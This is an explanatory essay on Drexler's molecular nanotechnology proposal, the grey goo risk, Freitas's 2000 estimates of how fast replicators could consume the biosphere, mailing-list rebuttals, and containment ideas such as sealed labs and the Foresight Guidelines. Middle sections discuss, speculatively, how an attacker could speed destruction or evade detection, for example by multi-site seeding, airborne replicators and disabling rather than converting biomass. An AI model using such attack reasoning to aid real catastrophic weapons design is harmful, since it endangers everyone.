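# Molecular nanotechnology, grey goo and the case for active shields

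## What molecular nanotechnology is and how the argument runs

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making products by placing molecules one at a time under programmed control. Some writers call it molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has built the machines it requires. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the idea in a journal article in 1981 and in a book for general readers in 1986. The book also warned that such machines might copy themselves out of control and destroy life on Earth. It argued that because others would eventually build them, a responsible group of countries should do so first and set up a defence.

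### What an assembler would do

The central machine in the proposal is the assembler. In their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on such designs, liken it to an industrial robot. A molecular arm picks up a reactive molecule, one that bonds readily with what it touches, carries it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, and presses it into place until a bond forms. The arm repeats this with each molecule, following a list of instructions. This is called mechanosynthesis, or chemistry by mechanical positioning.

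In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes substances in a liquid, and heat moves the molecules about until enough of them collide at the right angle and with enough energy to react. The chemist chooses the ingredients and the temperature but does not steer individual collisions. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that a machine holding the molecules could select one bond among many similar ones by position alone, and could supply the energy for a reaction that does not happen easily by pushing. Heat would still shake the machine's arm, but he estimated that in typical structures the shaking covers only a modest fraction of the distance between neighbouring atoms, so the tool should land where its operator wants it.

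Cells already contain something similar to an assembler, the ribosome, which makes proteins by reading a genetic message and adding amino acids one at a time to a growing chain. Freitas and Merkle explain that an assembler would extend this to three dimensions, controlling where each new piece goes and which way it faces, and could form several kinds of bond, while the ribosome forms only one. They also point out that Drexler did not propose a machine that could make everything.

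One of Drexler's later designs, which exists only on paper, is for an arm 100 nanometres long and 30 wide (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Not counting its base, the arm would have about 4 million atoms in 49 parts. Drexler calculated that it might make one error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations. At that rate, an arm that placed a billion molecules would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of making a single mistake.

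### Why the early proposals needed self-copying

A single assembler would be too slow to be of practical use for making anything a person could hold. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. An assembler that placed one atom every millionth of a second, the pace Drexler gave for a fast enzyme, would need more than a trillion years to finish the kilogram.

The work therefore needs an enormous number of assemblers running side by side, and the obvious way to get them cheaply is to have assemblers build more assemblers. The 1981 article notes in a parenthesis that automation could push labour costs towards zero, including the cost of the labour that makes more production equipment. Five years later this idea was central to the scheme. A machine that makes copies of itself is a replicator, and a population of replicators can grow by doubling. That growth would make the products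 cheap, but it would also make runaway replication dangerous.

However, a replicator that needs a special feedstock or outside instructions could not replicate out of control, because it would stop when the supply stopped. The fear of a global catastrophe concerns free-living replicators, which need neither and survive in nature as bacteria and weeds do. In a letter to readers in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled that his book had explained why sensibly designed assemblers would depend on specially prepared materials.

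By then he had also dropped tiny self-copying machines from his plans because he thought them needlessly complex and inefficient. He now favoured the nanofactory, an enclosed machine up to desktop size or larger, in which fixed molecular tools turn simple chemicals into finished goods. He estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. A nanofactory might well make the parts for another, but none of its own parts could operate and copy themselves in the open environment.

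### How this differs from the nanotechnology now on sale

Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology has little to do with assemblers. The label covers fine particles, thin coatings, new fibres and computer chips with very small features, all grouped together because of their small scale. Molecular nanotechnology is instead defined by a method of making things in which the maker decides where each molecule goes.

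Chip makers deposit and remove material in bulk, though chips are the products most easily confused with molecular nanotechnology because their parts are so small and their patterns so exact. Drexler wrote in 1981 that these processes handle "statistical populations of atoms", and that as devices shrink, the graininess of matter shows up as irregularities. An assembler would instead build up from single molecules.

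The two meanings share a name partly because of Drexler's success. A Japanese paper had used "nano-technology" in another sense in 1974, as the website Fourmilab notes, but Drexler's 1986 book made the term famous. By his account, researchers who already worked on small particles and coatings found that interest multiplied when they called their work nanotechnology, and government programmes followed, including the multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative that the United States launched in 2001. He is a party to the dispute, and others would give a different account. In practice, a booming trade in nanoparticles is almost no guide to whether assemblers are close.

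### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

Histories of the subject usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. The printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), proposes a chain of mechanical hands. An operator's levers would drive a set of hands at quarter size, which would build and work a set at one-sixteenth size, and so on. Each set would make ten copies of the next. Feynman wanted to end with "a billion tiny factories" working at once, and calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4000 scale would take less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Near the end, he asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, which he believed no law of physics prevented.

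Later accounts often treat Feynman's talk as the beginning of nanotechnology. But Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, found only seven references to it in scientific journals from the 1960s and 1970s. Drexler told Toumey that he came across a mention of the talk while looking for references for his own 1981 article. Feynman had the idea first, but Drexler seems to have developed his version largely independently.

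Feynman would have used large machines to make smaller ones, whereas Drexler's 1981 article started with proteins, which are already molecular in size and which genetic engineers were learning to make bacteria produce. Chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that engineers only needed to find some proteins that folded predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10<sup>1300</sup> different sequences, and even if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, 10<sup>600</sup> usable designs would remain. Protein machines would then build a second generation from stiffer, tightly bonded materials that could work without water and at extreme temperatures. Drexler argued by analogy with parts found in living things, such as the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail. He offered no detailed blueprint and mentioned the dangers in only half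 a sentence.

*Engines of Creation* (1986) discusses them at far greater length. In this popular book, Drexler presented the assembler to the public and asked what societies should do about it. *Nanosystems* (1992) makes the technical case. Its sixteen chapters begin with the physics of heat, error, damage and energy loss at molecular scale, move on to gears, bearings, mechanical computers and complete manufacturing systems, and end with possible ways to develop such systems from the laboratory methods of the day. Whether its calculations describe machines that anyone could build has been in dispute ever since.

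### Grey goo

People worried about self-copying machines before Drexler did. Freitas and Merkle trace the worry back to writers of the 1910s. In a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick, automatic factories built for a war keep stripping the planet of minerals after the war ends. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson said he expected people to build self-reproducing machines within the next century, and he thought that unwise use of them offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

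Drexler's machines were far smaller than these, small enough to drift on the wind. In "Engines of Destruction", the eleventh chapter of *Engines of Creation*, he imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He reported that people in the field already called this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but the name was meant to convey that something able to wipe out life might be duller than a single species of weed, since winning a contest for resources does not make the winner valuable. Drexler worried that grey goo could begin with an accident, and he also worried about deliberate use.

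The same chapter treats advanced artificial intelligence as a parallel danger. It concludes that nanotechnology and AI could bring "the ultimate tools of destruction" but are not inherently destructive. The next chapter weighs policies for both together.

### The argument in six steps

Drexler did not number his argument. Its parts lie scattered over those two chapters, mixed in with proposals and asides, but they separate fairly cleanly into six steps:

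1. Capability: people can build replicators, including free-living ones.
2. Harm: a single release could ruin the biosphere.
3. Spread: others will eventually build them, whatever any one group decides.
4. Defence lag: for a time, people will be able to build dangerous replicators but not a defence against them, because the attacker's machine is the simpler of the two.
5. Remedy: whoever gets the technology first must build a shield and keep the lead.
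6. Urgency: the breakthrough is near enough that preparation should start now.

The main evidence for Capability is life itself. Cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so such machines can exist. Drexler argued that evolution's failure to produce the artificial ones doesn't count against them, because evolution can only produce what it can reach in small steps. If it did count, the wheel would have to be useless too. Harm then follows from competition. If a machine can feed on living things, or on what they feed on, and does it better than they do, nothing obvious would stop it while any are left.

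Much of the political argument rests on the difficulty of stopping the technology from spreading. *Engines of Creation* argues that a researcher who abstains changes little, because "others will carry the work forward", and that a country that abstains hands the lead to another. Drexler saw no natural place to draw a line, since ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small and profitable steps. He also considered destroying the records of how the first assemblers were developed, but concluded that this would only delay the spread.

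The argument for defence lag is that a defence takes longer to design and test than an attack, because an attacker needs only one design that works, while a defence has to cope with the whole range of threats an intelligent opponent could devise. The defence Drexler had in mind, which he called an active shield, is an automated system that finds and destroys dangerous replicators much as white blood cells deal with germs. Somebody has to hold off the danger until such a shield is ready. For the Remedy, Drexler looked to what he called the leading force, the state or alliance that develops assemblers first. He wanted it to be the democracies, with enough of a lead to proceed carefully.

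On urgency, Drexler gave no firm date in 1981 and warned that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort involved, but the abstract of his article that year said the path "has implications for the present". By 1986 his reason for urgency was that trustworthy institutions take years to build, and he feared that democracies would fail more through sloth and incompetence than through malice. Twenty years later, he still thought that abilities on this scale might arrive sooner than most people expected.

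The steps depend on one another. Without Spread, the safest course might be not to build the machines. Without Defence lag, defenders could respond to threats as they appeared, so holding a lead would matter much less. Urgency is more separate, because the other five steps could all be true of a technology three centuries away, which would give nobody much reason to act this decade.

The nanotechnology case is one version of the proliferation argument, which holds that a catastrophic capability will spread, so its first responsible holder must use it to stop or contain the others. The AI version claims that somebody will eventually build a dangerously powerful and unsafe AI, so a careful developer must build a safe one first and use it to stop or contain the others. The nanotechnology version is a useful test because Drexler made it forty years ago, in enough detail to check step by step,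 about machines that still do not exist.

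## How fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere

Drexler's warning that replicators could turn the biosphere to dust in days rested on a rough estimate of how fast one machine could copy itself. He assumed that a flexible replicator would contain a billion atoms and could place a million atoms a second. As Freitas and Merkle recount, that gave a copying time of a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. The estimate did not include anything that might slow a whole population of such machines.

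In the spring of 2000, Robert Freitas tried to add numbers to the debate, soon after the computer scientist Bill Joy had published a widely read alarm about the technology. Freitas was then working at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) starts with a population that grows as fast as it can copy itself, then adds the limits one at a time. It concludes that waste heat is the tightest physical limit, and that the heat would reveal the replicators early enough for a defence to stop them. The first conclusion looks sounder than the second.

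### Growth with nothing in the way

If every newly made part goes to work at once, the mass of the replicators grows as

M(t) = M<sub>0</sub> · exp(t/τ)

where M<sub>0</sub> is the starting mass, t is the elapsed time and τ is the copying time. For the smallest machine he thought plausible, Freitas assumed two of Drexler's molecular arms and a simple computer, about 70 million atoms in all, with a mass of 1.7 × 10<sup>-18</sup> kilograms. Two arms performing a million operations a second each would need 35 seconds just to place the atoms, and he took 100 seconds as a reasonable minimum for the whole job. He also tried one second, but thought it probably out of reach, because arms moving that fast would overheat the machine and make it less reliable.

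Freitas estimated that all living things contain 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of carbon. Replicators built mostly of diamond-like carbon would have used it all up when their total mass reached about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, which is 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> times the mass of the first machine. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the growth would take about 76 copying times. At 100 seconds each, that is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it started on a copy, the population would instead double every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings would take about three hours.

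Almost all the damage would come at the end. Halfway through the two hours, the replicators would weigh about 45 grams altogether. Twelve minutes before the end, they would still have only a thousandth of their final mass.

The size of the biosphere hardly affects how long the replicators would take to consume it. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure. Using the lower estimate shortens the growth by only 69 seconds. The copying time matters far more, because the total time is proportional to it. With Drexler's copying time of a thousand seconds and his heavier machine, the formula gives about 20 hours, so "a matter of days" was not an exaggeration if only growth time is counted.

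Some bacteria already copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, but they have not consumed the biosphere. Freitas pointed out that they can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity.

### Distance and scarce elements

Replicators also have to reach the biomass they consume. Freitas assumed that they drift on the wind at about 10 metres a second, since machines that small could hardly fly faster under their own power. From one release site they would have to travel halfway round the planet, which would take about 30 days. The time falls to 3 days with 100 evenly spaced sites, 6 hours with 10,000 and 40 minutes with a million. He imagined aircraft scattering the seed replicators. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* also describes seeds being spread out first, and estimates that the 50 doublings that follow would take about 90 minutes.

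This limit matters most for accidents. A laboratory leak has one starting point, so it could not consume the biosphere in hours, however fast the machines copied themselves. An attacker with enough aircraft and time could remove the limit almost entirely by releasing replicators in many places.

The supply of chemical elements also limits how fast replicators could grow. The machine parts that Drexler and others had designed on paper contain eight elements, some of them scarce in living things. The worst shortage is of sulphur, which makes up between 3.65 and 7.98 percent of those designs by weight but only about 0.2 percent of a human body. A replicator might therefore have to process 19 to 41 times its own weight of food to collect enough. At the upper figure, growth that would otherwise take two hours would take three and a half days. Phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine could cause smaller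 delays. Freitas thought that designers could avoid most of these shortages by choosing other materials, and he did not rely on the shortages to slow replicators.

Rock was of little concern in his analysis because its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas the designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. Living matter, by contrast, supplies both carbon and fuel. A square metre of vegetated land holds roughly ten times the energy it receives as visible sunlight in a clear working day.

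### Waste heat

Molecular construction gives off heat. If replicators produced it faster than the Earth could radiate it into space, the surface would warm until their food boiled or burned. To find out how fast they could work, Freitas treated the planet as a warm ball and applied the Stefan-Boltzmann relation, by which the power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

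P = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε, which Freitas set at 0.97, measures how readily the surface radiates heat. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, enough in this simple model to hold the surface at 281 kelvins, or 8°C. At 285 kelvins the planet radiates about 1.85 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. The difference, 10<sup>16</sup> watts, is the most heat that replicators could release without warming the Earth by more than 4°C. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought it was close to the amount of warming that climatologists would notice immediately.

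He then looked at the last doubling, when half of all the conversion happens. He assumed that conversion would release 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter. For a biosphere of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, the total is 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Releasing that much energy at 10<sup>16</sup> watts takes 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 20 months, which is the paper's best-known figure.

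The figure is rough, partly because it covers only the last doubling. By Freitas's own rule, the whole heat-limited phase would last about twice as long, or more than three years. On the other hand, he took the 100 megajoules from Drexler, who meant it as the energy needed for each kilogram of finished product, and applied it to the entire biosphere. The replicators made in the last doubling would weigh about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilograms, and the heat from building those alone could escape in a little over two months. Breaking down the rest of the living matter would add some time. Using the lower census of biomass halves all of these times.

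Heat would greatly slow the later stages of replication. Freitas considered a case with warming to 300 kelvins, or 27°C. Machines with a 100-second copying time would grow freely until they weighed 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> kilograms, about 0.001 percent of the biosphere, which a single machine could reach in under two hours. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

In principle, the oceans could absorb the heat. Burning the whole biosphere would warm the land and sea by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. But Freitas argued that the replicators would be sitting on leaves and soil beneath a thin layer of still air, which insulates well. For a layer one centimetre thick, he calculated that consuming the biosphere over six months would make the lower side about 4°C warmer than the upper side. Consuming it in three hours would nominally require a difference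 of 7,000°C. The calculation is not physically realistic at that temperature, but the biomass would certainly have caught fire.

Designers could hide the heat by making the machines work slowly, but to destroy the biosphere the machines would still have to consume biomass faster than it regrows. Freitas estimated that this would mean removing somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass a year. Slower machines would be a chronic pest, and people would have years to find them.

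### How much rests on the energy figure

All of the heat-limited times are proportional to the energy released per kilogram, and Freitas published results for values a thousandfold apart. Converted from seconds, his minimum times for the last doubling are:

| Surface temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
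| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the 20 months shrink to 14 hours. Drexler had argued that this efficiency is possible in theory if engineers could develop a complete set of nearly reversible reactions, which waste almost no energy. Freitas replied that no known design comes close. The 100-megajoule figure is Drexler's estimate for systems whose designers did not prioritize saving energy.

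Life falls between the two. Freitas and Merkle later calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 48 megajoules per kilogram of new cell, and that their own first-generation assembler design would use between 3,800 and 15,000. At that rate, the last doubling with 4°C of warming would take at least 60 years. The figure of 100 megajoules may well be too favourable to the replicators for early machines, and it is a poor guide to what mature ones could do.

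No known general law of physics forces fast replicators to give off a lot of heat. Many scientists had read a 2013 result by the physicist Jeremy England as such a law, relating the energy a replicator dissipates to its rates of growth and decay. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such universal relationship can exist. When a replicator breaks down into waste, the process is different from the one that built it, so no general rule connects the two rates with the heat. Copying still takes energy, but the amount depends on the particular machine, and nobody has one to measure.

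Later writers have sometimes overlooked this range. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, asked whether astronomers could detect a planet that grey goo had destroyed. Citing Freitas, they say replicators could convert about a quarter of the biomass in as little as "a few weeks". That fits some of his cases, but others range from minutes to more than a year.

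### Finney's objections

The programmer Hal Finney responded within weeks on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a vague debate but disputed Freitas's conclusions from them. Several people replied over the next two days in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*.

Finney thought that the 20-month case made no sense. He argued that replicators would need 20 months only if their designer wanted to keep the warming undetectable throughout, and that people would notice missing cities long before they detected any warming. Bradbury (2000), who had reviewed the paper before publication, agreed. He said that the paper was meant to set limits and that a more realistic scenario would have needed much harder equations.

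Finney and Bradbury disagreed about energy. Finney pointed out that anyone designing replicators for stealth would make low heat a priority, so an estimate for designs that ignore it hardly applies. By Freitas's own figures, green plants need only about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. Machines that needed 10 megajoules would cut the seven-month case to about three weeks. Bradbury answered that plants' efficiency had evolved over billions of years and early engineers would not match it quickly. He also argued that saving energy means working slowly, and said he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient.

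Bradbury's point is fair for early machines but not very reassuring about later ones. He expected a prepared defence to take days to weeks to deploy, which is well within seven months but may be longer than three weeks. Finney, by contrast, overstated the speed when he suggested that efficient machines might finish in 76 seconds, a figure that comes from Freitas's formula with a one-second copying time and no heat limit.

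Finney's more damaging complaint was that Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy. To catch replicators hidden in living tissue, Freitas had imagined microscopic monitors that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney objected that Freitas assumed defenders could do this while attackers could not even match the efficiency of a leaf. If the defence needs some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, cruder replicators could destroy the world long before it is ready. Freitas's paper does not solve this problem, which is the same defence lag Drexler described. Bradbury replied that the defence would begin with ordinary heat sensors and improve along with the threat, and that breaking a machine takes far less energy than building one.

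The two sides also disagreed about how much warning heat sensors could give. Bradbury argued in another message that existing instruments could detect very small hot spots. An unsigned message in the thread, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), apparently Finney's, considers an attacker who first spreads billions of seeds. Defenders might be able to strike a few hundred hot spots from space, but not billions. If the replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds, their power output would rise within about ten minutes from enough to warm the planet by 4°C to enough to bring it to the boiling point of water. Better sensors would add little warning, because an hour earlier there would be almost nothing to detect.

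A few days later, Peter McCluskey checked the heat calculation in a post to another mailing list, *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000). He observed that replicators do not have to convert the biosphere to kill it. A machine might turn a tenth of the nearby living matter into copies, cut up the rest and store it for later. The destruction could then spread about ten times faster than Freitas's limit suggests, and McCluskey saw no reason to think this was the most dangerous strategy. He proposed calculating the limit from the least energy needed to disable living things. He also cited wildfires, AIDS and military invasions as examples of threats that do great harm even when detected early.

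Freitas had partly conceded the point about killing. His paper describes a malicious version in which replicators multiply quietly to a critical number, stop copying themselves and only then start to destroy. He advised catching them in the first phase, because defenders lose most of their advantages in the second. But the 20-month and seven-month figures are for complete conversion, which an attacker would not need.

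### Replicators in the air

Freitas also considered replicators that would first grow on nonliving material and attack living matter later. On the seabed they might feed on methane. He calculated that they would measurably warm the bottom water by the time they weighed 20 million kilograms, having used less than a billionth of the available carbon. At the thousand-second copying time he assumed for this case, unrestricted growth would consume the rest in about six hours, although distance and scarce energy would probably make it take considerably longer. Machines built from the elements in rock and powered by sunlight would be slower, needing at least 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere.

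The airborne case is much harder to reconcile with his conclusion. The replicators float in the atmosphere, run on sunlight, and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. They would kill by blocking sunlight. Carbon is the scarcest ingredient, and a smaller machine can gather enough of it sooner because it has more surface area for its mass. But ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, so the machine must be large enough to carry a shield. Freitas settled on a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it graphite shielding, and a copying time of 2,750 seconds.

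At that pace, the descendants of one machine would block 1 percent of the sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. Freitas judged that instruments measuring sunlight could detect a 1 percent change. The hundredfold growth from 1 to 100 percent would take 2,750 × ln 100 seconds, or about 3.5 hours. Freitas wrote in the same paper's abstract that all the scenarios "appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring".

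He answered that exponential growth ends once the sky is full, because the machines then shade one another and their production levels off at a steady rate. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, and defenders could catch up in that time. He is right that growth would level off, but by then the machines would already have blocked the sunlight. The net of defensive machines he proposed would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, although he thought faster filters were possible. He also hoped that better dust monitors could detect the replicators at less than a hundred-millionth of their full number, which would lengthen the warning to about 14 hours.

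Freitas ignored the time the dust would need to spread when he calculated the two days. Winds would take weeks to carry dust from a single release around the world, and the first machines would shade one another locally long before then. So the 3.5-hour figure applies to an attacker who has already seeded the whole atmosphere.

In his second message (2000), Finney called this "an amazingly virulent threat" and found the proposed defence unpromising, since defenders would have to start again if they missed any of the machines. But he doubted that anyone could build a replicator from those four elements alone, because most designs also use others. Freitas thought it very difficult but possible in theory.

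Yudkowsky (2000) disputed the radiation estimate in the same thread. Freitas had assumed that one broken bond disables a machine. That assumption is cautious when the aim is to show that such machines could work, but it risks underestimating how fast they could multiply. Sturdier machines would need less shielding, so they could be smaller and quicker. In the extreme case of a bare core 59 nanometres in radius, Freitas's formulas would give a copying time of about ten minutes, and only about 45 minutes between detection and darkness.

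### The machine behind the numbers

All of these calculations are about machines that nobody has designed. For the main case, Freitas had to assume a replicator that can digest every kind of living matter, from wood to bone, and turn it into precise parts. His figure of 70 million atoms allows for arms and a computer, but it isn't based on a worked-out digestive system. A larger or slower machine would lengthen all the growth times.

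Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five abilities that such a tiny machine would need. It must move through the environment, keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell, carry a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them, break down random chemicals into simple ones, and build new machines from the result. Nothing in physics appears to forbid the combination, but it would take a great deal of deliberate engineering, and Freitas thought it highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. Breaking down the chemicals may be the hardest part. The University of Toronto Magazine reported that Drexler himself, writing with Chris Phoenix in 2004, argued that natural chemicals are too varied for runaway replication to occur.

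A replicator that consumes only one material would be much easier to design. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from replicators that consume a uniform, energy-rich material found almost everywhere. His main example was tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, with traffic carrying the machines from road to road. He estimated the world's road asphalt at about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> kilograms, equal to 0.6 percent of the biosphere's mass. Losing it would be an economic disaster but would not destroy the forests.

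## Preventing accidents: built-in limits, the Foresight Guidelines and nanofactories

From 1986 on, Drexler argued that engineers could prevent accidental runaway replication by leaving out the abilities a machine would need to survive in the wild. At first he and his colleagues expected to build tiny self-copying machines and restrain them. By 2004 they thought manufacturers could do without such machines, and they worried much more about people who would build dangerous ones on purpose.

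### Limits inside the replicator

*Engines of Creation* describes several ways to make replicators "useful but harmless", a phrase Drexler repeated in 2006. Designers could fit each machine with a counter that stops it after a set number of copies. They could make it depend on an artificial "vitamin", a substance it needs but cannot make or find in nature. Or they could build it to work only in laboratory conditions.

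The counter is the weakest of these safeguards. Counters can break, and a replicator with a broken one keeps copying itself after other replicators have stopped. If its copies inherit the fault, they soon outnumber the machines that work properly. Natural selection would then favour the machines that the designers wanted to avoid, so Drexler wanted replicators that could not evolve. They would check their instructions for copying errors, so that a faulty set would not produce a slightly different machine.

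Making a machine depend on a "vitamin", a substance it needs but cannot make, is a more reliable limit because it doesn't rely on any part working. The machine stops when the substance runs out, and a random fault is very unlikely to give it a new chemical process for making more.

Drexler and Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to educate the public about nanotechnology, developed the point with Gayle Pergamit in a popular book, *Unbounding the Future* (1991). They imagined somebody building grey goo replicators and relying on a built-in clock to switch them off, until a clock failed. They compared relying on the clock to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch.

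They proposed a rule that no replicator should be able to run on a fuel that is plentiful in nature. An industrial replicator would then float in a tank of special chemicals. It would be about as likely to escape as a car is to go wild and live on tree sap, because accidents can make machines crash or explode but do not give them complicated new abilities.

In the same book, Merkle gave an economic reason to expect that companies would follow the rule. A bacterium has to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds, which is worth the effort because its surroundings are hostile and keep changing. In a factory that supplies the parts, a machine that could also make them from scratch would waste time and energy, so the safe design should also be cheaper.

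Freitas and Merkle later recommended a further limit, the broadcast architecture. The replicator carries no blueprint. A computer outside it sends every instruction, so the machine stops when the signal stops. They thought this "virtually eliminates" the likelihood of replication outside a highly artificial setting. They also wanted assemblers to take their carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so that the machines would not compete with living things for food.

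Freitas and Merkle describe one system that combines broadcast instructions with parts and power from outside. Microscopic robot arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling in number from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on until the surfaces are full. This growth is exponential, as in the grey goo calculations, but the arms cannot work without ready-made parts, a power supply and a computer to coordinate them.

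### Sealed labs and limited assemblers

Researchers would still want to try out new designs, including some that lacked these limits. For them, Drexler proposed the sealed assembler lab in *Engines of Creation*. It is a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. The user moves simulated molecules on a screen, and a real molecular arm inside the device makes the same movements. The workspace is a sphere no wider than a human hair, which would still leave room for millions of assemblers. From the outside in, its layers are:

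1. sensors that detect any attempt to puncture or remove the covering;
2. a thick shell of diamond composite, strong enough to contain an explosion;
3. heat insulation;
4. a demolition charge the size of a peppercorn, made of tiny blocks of metal and oxidizer with electrical igniters;
5. a smaller composite shell;
6. more sensors, which can also set off the charge;
7. the workspace.

If either set of sensors detects a breach, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and heats the workspace beyond the melting point of any substance. The diamond shell holds in the pressure. Thin wires carry power and signals through the layers, so only information can leave the lab.

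The small scale makes such a prison more plausible. *Unbounding the Future* points out that a wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate the device. The book also suggests that researchers could use these labs remotely. Somebody in Texas might run experiments in a Maine laboratory that keeps its customers' designs secret but has a duty to regulators to let out only information.

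Outside the labs, people would use limited assemblers, which make only approved products and cannot copy themselves. Once a new device had passed inspection, limited assemblers could make it so cheaply that the main cost might be the designer's royalty. The 1991 book recommends loose rules because few people have a motive to go underground if they can easily get what they want legally, which leaves the police with fewer suspects to watch.

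The sealed lab guards well against leaks but much less well against deliberate misuse. It is built to let information out, and that includes a tested design for a dangerous replicator. The design is harmless only while nobody outside has an unrestricted assembler to build it with. The scheme therefore depends on someone keeping control of unrestricted assemblers, which brings back the problem of stopping their spread.

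### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, drafted a code of conduct from many of these ideas at a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, the entrepreneur James Bennett, and Neil Jacobstein, who later rewrote the code several times. Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde also took part.

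Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to the US Congress that June. The group was still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's article appeared in April 2000. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, but he contributed to a discussion of the draft in May and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. In June 2000 the Foresight Institute put version 3.7 on the web for comment.

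The firmest design rule in the Foresight Guidelines is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the other rules use softer words such as "should" and "discouraged". Under these, designers should build in safety mechanisms such as dependence on a single artificial fuel or vitamin, broadcast control, or a date on which the device stops working. They could also route control signals through the whole device, so that a piece that breaks off cannot work alone. Replicating systems should leave an audit trail, and developers should guard their designs against theft.

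Another rule is that if a replicator carries its own blueprint, the designer should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole thing. In a living cell, one wrong letter usually leaves the rest of the gene readable, and occasionally the altered gene works better than the original. In an encrypted blueprint, one wrong digit produces nonsense, so copying errors can't create the slightly different working machines that evolution requires. Encryption would also make the design harder for outsiders to steal, but it would not stop a designer who holds the key from deliberately changing the machine.

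Under the access rules, anyone could have the products unless a particular product threatened global security, but developers would share advanced manufacturing capability only with responsible parties who had agreed to the Guidelines. Insurers could offer discounts to those who complied, and governments, companies and individuals who refused would have less access to patents, technology and markets. Such penalties could work only if the people who accept the rules also own the best technology. Drexler makes the same assumption about his leading force.

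#### Bans and treaties

The drafters did not want a ban. They conceded that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but argued that one that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it, putting countries that obeyed the ban at an economic and military disadvantage. They saw reasonable arguments for and against a treaty, and as a group endorsed no specific one.

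This argument is weaker than its arithmetic suggests, because it assumes that a tiny minority could develop assemblers alone. The work might need a large, long programme that a ban would slow down or expose. The argument is much stronger once working assemblers exist, because a small group would then only need to obtain one and copy it. It also counts against the Guidelines themselves, since anyone willing to defy a treaty backed by inspectors would be unlikely to obey a voluntary code.

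Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, the sixth version of the guidelines, conceded that most guidelines and built-in controls "can be circumvented by a sophisticated and determined adversary". He argued against bans by citing the biological weapons treaty, which he said was "being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". He acknowledged that controls on nuclear weapons had partly worked, but attributed this to the scarcity of the raw materials. Mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is widely available.

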